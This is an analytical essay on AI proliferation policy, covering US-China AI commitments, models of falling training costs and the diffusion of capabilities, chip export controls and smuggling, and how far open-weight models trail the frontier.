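On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents, which Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, describes as incidents that threaten national security. Less than a week later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical passages on AI, which establish a dialogue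 "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American version uses the term "super intelligence" only because President Trump dislikes the term AI and has renamed the whole technology, so the wording doesn't mean that the two governments have adopted Hendrycks's views about superintelligence.

In a November speech, Bessent said that the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release but had made no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on minimum guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also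 rejected global regulation of AI that day. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

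| Commitment | Who made it public, and how | Would it keep AI from small groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the strongest models from non-state actors | Bessent, in an interview, May 2026 | Yes, if the two countries carried it out |
| Hold a dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing, September 2026 | Only if they choose to discuss it |
| Open a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing, September 2026 | No, but it could help after an attack |
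| Exchange methods for testing models | Bessent, in a speech, November 2026 | Perhaps, by improving safeguards |
| Set minimum guardrails | News reports of the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Unclear without details |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview, November 2026 | No, it concerns the two countries' own forces |

The incident channel is close to the hotline Chan suggested. The September passages include neither of his other two suggestions and do not mention terrorists, criminals or any other non-state actor. Officials may be discussing those suggestions in private. But the aim that Bessent announced in May has not yet led China to promise publicly to keep any model from anyone.

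Chips are an even harder subject. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the United States kept its export controls out of the September talks. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened those controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. Hendrycks distinguishes such controls, which are aimed at China, from tracking chips to keep them away from terrorists. China may find it hard to accept chip tracking while the export controls are in force, because telling the United States where all its best chips are would also reveal which ones it was not supposed to have.

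## The view that the frontier can be restricted but a fixed capability cannot

Several researchers expect, as Choussat does, that the price of any given capability will keep falling while the biggest spenders stay ahead. They argue that governments therefore have a fair chance of limiting who reaches the frontier, but a poor chance of limiting who eventually gets a fixed capability. Chip controls, for example, may slow a company that wants to train the world's best model while doing almost nothing to stop someone who wants one as good as last year's best.

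Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the argument into a formal model. They credit much of it to Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe, who in 2020 made a similar argument about training data.

### Access and performance

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Chips did more work per dollar, and researchers had found methods that needed fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues combine the two causes in one formula:

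p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money an actor spends on training compute. The function fₕ converts that money into a number of operations, and fₐ converts the operations into p, the trained model's performance on a direct measure such as its error in predicting the next word. The formula does not depend on the exact shape of either function. Pilz and colleagues assume only that both improve over time, so the same spending yields a better model each year.

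This improvement has two results. Reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given amount of spending also yields higher performance, which they call the performance effect. A new training method produces both effects at once.

They illustrate this with three actors who want "Capability X", which a model gains when its performance crosses a threshold. At first nobody can train such a model. As efficiency improves, a large investor can train one, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. But by the time the individual has Capability X, the large investor's models are far beyond it.

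Whoever spends the most will have the best model at any given time, as long as more spending improves performance. The formula does not give the length of that lead, and a two-month lead would be much less useful to a government than a five-year one.

The model also ranks actors by money alone, which suits companies better than states. China has plenty of money, but American export controls mean that a Chinese company gets fewer operations per dollar than an American one, so its fₕ in the formula is lower. Export controls can therefore hold back a rich follower without reducing its budget.

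### Where the pattern breaks

Pilz and colleagues start by assuming, for simplicity, that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods and chips, and that nobody can use a model that somebody else trained. They then drop each of these assumptions.

Leading companies have greatly increased their spending, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 had cost three years earlier.

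The leaders also keep some improvements to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019, but published almost none for GPT-4. Such methods now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change companies and independent discovery by other researchers. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and probably pay less for them than their customers do. A follower's costs may therefore fall more slowly than a leader's.

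Performance ceilings instead help followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute than its competitors can hardly do better. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a filter already catches most abusive messages and a more capable model would make little difference to the filter's users.

Some kinds of misuse may also stop benefiting from greater model capability beyond a certain point. Once a model can answer every question a novice poisoner would think to ask, a much stronger model may add nothing for that novice. The leader would still be years ahead in research mathematics, but that lead would not help keep poisons from the novice.

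Released weights are the largest exception to this pattern. When Meta published the weights of its model Llama 2 in July 2023, people who could never have paid to train the model could run it. Someone who steals weights can do the same. For an actor with the skill to train models, the falling cost of training therefore roughly sets the latest date at which it can get a capability. It may get the capability years earlier if a developer releases its weights or guards them carelessly.

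A dangerous model also doesn't have to begin at the frontier. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that such specialised tools could help people design biological weapons. A government that watched only the largest training runs would miss these tools.

### How long the wait might be

Some illustrative numbers show how the access effect works. Suppose that it costs C = $1 billion today to train a model with a certain capability, and that the cost falls by a factor of r every year. After t years the cost is C/rᵗ. An actor with a budget of B can afford it when C/rᵗ equals B, which happens after

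t = ln(C/B) / ln r

years. The table gives the result for three budgets and three rates. On RAND's scale of attackers, $1 million is what a leading criminal or terrorist group can put into one operation, and $10,000 is the budget of a capable professional who works alone.

| Budget | Cost falls 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
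| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| $10,000 | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

At the threefold rate, each tenfold cut in the budget adds 2.1 years, as would a tenfold increase in the starting price. An error about today's cost therefore does little harm compared with an error about the rate, which changes every number in the row.

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the gain from better methods, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all of them a factor of about three or four a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of three for methods and 1.3 for cheaper hardware, which together cut the cost about fourfold a year. At that rate, the group with $1 million would wait five years.

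The sixtyfold rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 essay from MIRI, an American research institute. The essay measures how quickly the least training compute used by any model to reach each level of ability fell over time. The result depends partly on the weight given to each level. One reader commented that 60 was an overestimate but that three was too low for actors who are catching up. The reader also pointed out that estimates based only on the first stage of training leave out what a follower gains from distillation and from the later training that makes a model more useful.

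At a threefold rate, a government that kept all the weights secure would have about six years before the best-funded criminals could train the model themselves, and at a sixtyfold rate it would have less than two.

All these figures probably make training look more affordable for the criminals than it would be, because the example leaves out data and salaries. Most small groups would rent a model or run a downloaded one anyway, rather than train their own, so the price that matters to them is the price of using a model.

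In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. For models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. Better methods accounted for roughly a factor of three, and cheaper hardware and competition between sellers accounted for the rest. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The price of a new and expensive skill may therefore fall faster than the average suggests.

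Over the same period, the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning for each answer. The two trends that Pilz and colleagues describe for training therefore appear in run-time prices as well. The exact rates are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a range of 1.54 to 6.75 times a year around Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the gains from better methods. If training costs fell at those rates, the group with $1 million would wait sixteen years at the slowest rate and under four at the fastest.

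Leicht makes the same point about Claude Mythos. Models with its present abilities may become very cheap, but he expects its successor to cost more than Mythos did. Efficiency gains therefore help a scammer, who only needs a model good enough to fool the victim, much more than they help a country or company that needs the best AI because its competitors have it.

### Toner's two kinds of target

Helen Toner based a policy argument on these trends in 2025. She accepts most of the case for alarm about misuse: AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release new diseases, some groups would certainly try, nobody can reliably stop them now, and one success could kill thousands or millions of people. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands indefinitely.

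Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given date. A government might choose it to learn how close companies are to AI that matches people at most kinds of work, and it can then concentrate on the few projects that use the most chips. The other kind is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. That ability may first appear in the world's largest data centre, but it will spread beyond it.

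Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem. A group that wants to release smallpox needs a model capable enough to help, and it doesn't matter to the group whether other models are better.

Toner illustrates the difficulty by imagining that each year a bomb could be made with less uranium, at a lower level of enrichment. Inspectors could begin by watching mines and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large piece of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more intrusive and catch less.

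Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing needed to train a model of a given capability has been falling. At the rates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors who looked only for clusters of 10,000 chips would have missed the smaller cluster.

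Bernardi and colleagues had already made much the same distinction in 2024. In their view, controls on an absolute level of ability would affect more and more small actors and might one day reach individual citizens, which they considered impractical and undesirable. Controls on whoever is ahead at the time could remain feasible for longer.

Some people argue that only the frontier matters, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. In cybersecurity, a strong model can find the flaws in a bank's software before a weaker one does, though someone must still install the fixes. Pilz and colleagues are more pessimistic about biology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. They also expect the defenders' advantage to be smallest against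 hostile states and irresponsible companies, which can train models much closer to the frontier than any individual can.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner wants governments to use the adaptation buffer to build defences rather than try to deny others a capability permanently. Her suggestions for defending against cyber attacks include helping power and water companies improve their security, putting the newest hacking skills into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. Against biological attacks, she suggests better screening of DNA orders, stocks of protective equipment, systems that detect outbreaks early, and vaccines that work against many diseases. Toner says she is no expert in either field and means these as a sketch.

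Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they take effect. If a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into revealing passwords, the target company can make its employees' addresses harder to find, so that the criminal has trouble sending the emails. It can also train employees to recognise the emails and limit how many people have access to secret files. Finally, it can put false documents on its servers to make a successful theft less useful. These measures all help regardless of which model the criminal has or how he got it.

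Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread by keeping new frontier models private and waiting months or years before anybody releases an open equivalent. The other is to recognise a dangerous capability sooner, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people trying to make a weapon. In 2025, she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

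She does not promise that this will be enough. If AI improves very quickly, several new threats could arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and conflict between states. The buffer might be too short, or old infrastructure too hard to repair. Somebody could also invent a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then get almost no warning, because attackers would already have the weights.

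The argument also covers only misuse. Societies have often learned to live with tools that criminals can abuse, but they have no experience of machines that are smarter than people and act against them. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines.

The buffer also has a different length for each class of actor. In the illustrative example, at the threefold rate, a company with $100 million reaches the capability after about two years and a lone professional after more than ten. Governments could use those extra years only if the company does not publish its model. If the company publishes it, the professional can download it after about two years too.

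### The cost of keeping up controls

Sytsma takes an economic approach to the same problem in the RAND framework of August 2026. Actors are at what Sytsma calls the adoption margin when a capability is worth about as much to them as it costs to acquire. Export controls or rules for renting chips raise that cost, which mainly changes the decisions of actors near the margin. If a gang expects to make $5 million from a model that costs $4 million to get, a rule that adds $2 million to the cost will probably deter it. The same rule would have little effect on a government that values the capability at $10 billion.

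Even the gang may be able to afford the capability if it waits. In the illustrative example, a control that doubles the cost of a capability delays each buyer by ln 2 / ln r years, where r is the factor by which costs fall each year. The delay is less than eight months if costs fall threefold a year, and less than four if they fall tenfold. To gain the same delay again, the government would have to double the cost a second time. Sytsma therefore treats such controls as a way to delay access, and warns that they can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

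Enforcement meanwhile becomes harder as the cost falls, because more actors seek the capability than the government is willing to allow, and it must find and stop the rest. If every tenfold fall in cost brought ten times as many actors within reach, and the government had to inspect each of them, its work would also grow tenfold, roughly every two years if the cost falls threefold a year. Sytsma recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Checks at a handful of chipmakers or cloud companies would probably meet that standard, unlike visits to every buyer.

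In Sytsma's framework, such a system fails only when three conditions hold at once, so falling costs alone are not enough. Policy can influence two of the three. The framework is deliberately simple and cannot predict when a system will fail. The outcome depends heavily on how many of the new actors are dangerous, and most of those newly able to afford a strong biology model will be students and drug companies. A government could let them have it and look for the few who intend harm, but it would have to tell the two groups apart.

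Sytsma would use the time gained to work on safeguards around the other things an attacker needs, which fits with Toner's advice. They also agree that controls can be worth having even if they eventually fail.

### Where restrictions can work

Toner thinks that restrictions are most likely to work at the frontier, where the actors are great powers and large companies, and least likely to work against terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about whom to restrict, since it would deny dangerous AI to terrorists and rely on deterrence between great powers. Toner leaves aside its plan for deterrence by sabotage, so the disagreement is only about access.

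Chips are the clearest case. Toner thinks export controls can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement, but that it is much more realistic to use them to limit how many actors can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. She also doubts that security features in chips would stop terrorists, as Hendrycks and his co-authors hope, but thinks they might help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement. Toner and Hendrycks could therefore support the same security features for different reasons.

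Toner has good grounds for her view of the long run. No plausible inspection system could cover every gaming computer, and the cost of reaching a fixed capability keeps falling. But she may give up on denial too early. At the slower rates of cost decline, even the richest criminal groups could not train a dangerous model for five or six years after it first appeared. Until then, they could get one only if somebody published, sold or lost it, and governments might be able to prevent that by supervising only a few dozen companies. The rules would have to cover both Chinese and American companies, and would become harder to enforce each year as more firms could afford to train such a model.

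The main disagreement is therefore about how long the restriction has to last. Toner objects chiefly to policies that run for more than a couple of years. She finds that many people who call for non-proliferation only want a delay of about that length, because they expect very rapid progress and worry at least as much about AI taking over as about misuse. She objects little to their position. But she reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

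After Anthropic announced Mythos, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warned in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors could take money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable computer systems. The warning applies most strongly to cyber attacks, because those repairs would be useful whichever model an attacker had.

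Restrictions that stop the frontier from advancing would also work only for a time. Pilz and colleagues consider a case in which the leading developers pause because their next models would be too dangerous. The pause would work at first, while only a few companies could train such models. But the level at which the leaders stopped would then be a fixed capability. Unless research into better methods and chips stopped as well, the cost of reaching it would keep falling, and more and more actors would be able to train the models the leaders had refused to.

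## What keeps rival states and large companies from building frontier models?

Training a frontier model requires money, electricity, data, advanced chips and engineers who have done similar work. Different actors are short of different things. China has plenty of money and electricity, but American law limits its access to the best chips. Amazon has more AI computing power than all Chinese companies combined, yet its leading open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed models in December 2026.

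### Money, electricity and data

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4's. That figure covers only the final run, not the many smaller models that developers train first to find out what works. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two smaller developers in China, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs used less than half of each company's research computing. If a final run costs $500 million and makes up a fifth of the total, the whole project needs $2.5 billion of computing.

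A company that wants to keep up must also pay for the next model and for the computers that serve its customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, more than most countries spend on their armed forces in a year.

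These sums rule out most states and nearly all companies, but not great powers or the richest technology firms. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic suggests that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop the leaders from expanding soon. Chinese developers are poorer, and the six largest together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Investors have made up some of the difference. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek, which developed the R1 model, raised $7 billion in its first financing deal.

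Electricity is less of an obstacle for states. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, but China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, France exports its surplus and the Gulf states have cheap gas. Companies are more constrained, because a large site can wait years for a grid connection. Inferior chips also waste power. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that Huawei's older 910C chip uses roughly three times as much energy as its newer 950DT to produce the same amount of text, and that the 950DT is about as efficient as Nvidia's GB300. China can afford the extra electricity.

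Training text is the easiest thing to get of all that a frontier model requires. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 35 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Later stages of training need harder material, such as programming tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers pay experts to write this material or use other models to generate it, and a follower can save money through distillation, which means training on a leading model's outputs. A lack of data therefore probably doesn't keep any great power or large company from building a frontier model, though a state that wants a model in a rare language may not find enough text.

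### Who has the chips

Even well-funded states and companies can't always buy AI chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of total AI computing power, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). The American government can therefore influence most of the world's supply by regulating a handful of firms.

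Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 per cent of the world total. A separate Epoch AI estimate, which counts purchases by Chinese companies, puts their share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the top American cloud companies.

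A state or company that is behind also has to buy more computing power every year to avoid falling further behind. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a country that doubled the computing power it bought every year would still see its share of sales shrink.

### China under the chip controls

The United States has loosened its controls on China and then tightened them again within a single year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the government would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 chip for China with case-by-case review. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) opposed such sales. It calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories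 could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

In May, the bureau confirmed that selling advanced chips to a company headquartered in China requires a licence wherever the chips are going, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. But a Chinese developer could still rent a server in another country without importing anything. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

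The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), published on 15 November, announced a rule meant to bring such rentals into line with the controls on shipments. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries. The rule is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

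China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. That is about a quarter as many as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power, so Huawei's total computing output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The most urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's entire supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

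Export controls also deny China the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so its chipmakers can fit only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

But 4 per cent of a very large number may be enough to train a good model. Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses an average of only 48 billion of them for each token. Cunningham estimates the computing needed with a standard rule of thumb:

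C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training LongCat took an estimated 10²⁵ operations (6 × 48 billion weights used for each token × 35 trillion tokens of training text). Cunningham thinks the final run could have taken about 33 days, probably on chips similar to one of Huawei's older designs. LongCat shows that China can carry out a large training run without American chips, but because it is clearly weaker than the leading models, it doesn't show whether China could train a frontier model that way.

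Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, but if the amount was the same as for LongCat, Cunningham estimates that the first and largest stage of training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used about twenty times as many. A cluster of 50,000 Huawei 950DT chips could do a K3-sized run in roughly 49 days (range 33 to 146), while the same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in about five.

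A 49-day run is slow but manageable. The months of experiments before it are harder, and Cunningham estimates that a laboratory would need 50,000 to 100,000 of the Huawei chips for much of a year. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important runs. Chinese chips are more useful for running a finished model, which depends heavily on memory, than for training one. Four of Huawei's newer chips can roughly replace one GB300 for running a model, but training takes eight to ten.

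Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", and that talent and technology were not the main problem. The remark comes from meeting minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang was raising money at the time, so he had reason to stress a shortage that money might relieve. Fortune notes that Bloomberg had not verified a transcript of such a meeting that was posted online.

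Later events fit what Liang said. From 15 November, DeepSeek's users ran into limits on how much they could chat with its models, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an article on how Chinese laboratories are trying to grow despite a shortage of computing power. Tencent said the same month that its next model would be late. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that an analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed American chip controls for such delays.

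The controls mainly limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve. Chinese companies have still trained strong models.

### Smuggled chips

Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed they were. He maintained that the company had complied with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

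The senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials are investigating. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and in June 2025 it put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he did not believe at the time that Megaspeed was sending chips to China, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

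Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to keep denying the smuggling, so its admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, though much less informative about the scale. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI computing power. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the evidence comes from customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, so the mismatch suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it.

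The table uses H100-equivalents, a measure of nominal computing power. The figure for Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. The other figures come directly from Epoch AI, including the world total from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and the Horinger figure from *Huawei Horinger*.

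| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| All AI chips in the world, May 2026 | about 20 million |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, Tennessee | about 1.2 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 |

On these estimates, smuggling has given China about as much computing power as Huawei makes in nine months. That is enough to fill eight sites the size of Horinger, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to train one good model. But it is less than 3 per cent of what Nvidia will make in 2026, so smuggling on this scale can keep Chinese developers competing without giving China computing power close to America's.

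### Rich companies that fell behind

Chips alone do not determine who builds the best models, since the five American companies that own most of them do not have the five best models. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's computing power comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon.

Elon Musk's company xAI shows how quickly a newcomer can catch up. Musk started it in 2023 and hired researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other laboratories. In 2024, the company installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months, and brought in gas turbines so it didn't have to wait for grid power. In July 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked xAI's Grok 4 above every other model. The company is now part of SpaceX, which owns the Colossus 2 data center.

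The founder's wealth paid for xAI's chips, but the company also had people who had trained large models elsewhere. xAI's success therefore doesn't show that money alone is enough, only that an American company with enough money could buy the chips, hire experienced people and reach the frontier in about two years.

Meta's Llama 3.1 model was only about two months behind the best closed models when it came out in 2024. But Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and Meta responded by spending heavily on people. It paid about $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. Meta already owned vast numbers of chips, so it evidently thought it lacked the right team.

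Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, when the model was about six months behind. That lag shows that a company with enormous resources doesn't automatically lead, but it doesn't show how close Amazon could get if it tried harder. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it can profit from frontier AI without building the best model itself. It may also have a better model that it hasn't published.

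Even a company with chips, money and experienced researchers can fall behind the leading developers. Google designs its own AI chips, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yet Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon, released to the public in October, was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. It scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, while the two leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 169. A Google model from early September had scored 157.

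Know-how seems to spread faster than chips do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out tasks. In each era, a leading laboratory pulled ahead with an advance, then others worked out what it had done and copied it. Open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. That is only two comparisons, so the evidence for a trend is weak, but it suggests that no laboratory keeps a method to itself for long.

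Employees take some of that knowledge with them when they leave. DeepSeek reportedly made its investors promise not to recruit its staff or encourage them to start competing companies, according to GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026).

A follower who knows which methods worked should also need fewer experiments. Epoch AI looked for evidence of this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax used a larger share of its research computing for final training runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai did not. Too few companies have published such figures to establish how much a follower saves.

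### France and the Gulf

France has some of the necessary know-how. Researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and by the end of that year it had published a model that roughly matched GPT-3.5, which was then about a year old. As a company in an allied country, Mistral can buy Nvidia's chips, but it has much less to spend on them than Anthropic does. The €1.7 billion it raised in September 2025 was a large sum for a European start-up, but it would pay for less than three weeks of computing at the rate Anthropic was spending a year later.

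The Gulf states may be able to buy enough chips to train a frontier model. In November 2025, the American government approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. By Cunningham's figures, 35,000 of these chips could in theory do a final training run the size of Kimi K3's in about a week. Neither company has become known for a frontier model, partly because Gulf data centres also serve American customers and partly because the region has few people who have trained such models.

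Gulf governments could try to hire them, as xAI did, but they would still depend on Washington for chips. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) describes how the United States can make access to American technology conditional on support for its security interests. Epoch AI also warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI.

Neither approach has yet brought any country other than the United States and China to the frontier. Poleg finds that these two countries account for nearly all the training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database as of August 2026. In Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of large AI clusters, even Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares.

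### What a lag of 93 days means

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka uses an index from Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day on which a closed model available to the public scored at least as high:

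lag = today's date − date when a public closed model first reached the same score

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out. A comparison made just after a big open-weight release will make followers look closer than one made just before.

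Lags at release have not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Claude Mythos Preview would not have counted while only selected defenders could use it. American laboratories may therefore lead Moonshot by more than 93 days. But the comparison also omits Chinese models with unpublished weights, and if one of those is better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, China as a whole trails by less than Moonshot does.

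Models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly in particular skills. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind overall at release, but the best American models did far better than it in the government test on flaws in Chrome.

A great power that is three months behind the frontier still has the capability it needs for most uses. An army that wants AI to translate intercepted messages or plan its supplies needs a model that can do the job, and will probably take longer than three months to introduce it. Any given capability that an American model has today is likely to be available to China soon, unless China's rivals have a large lead that they haven't made public.

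The lag matters more when the advantage comes from being first. If a country finds a flaw in widely used software three months before its rival does, it can repair its own systems and break into the rival's. Three months could also be decisive in the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

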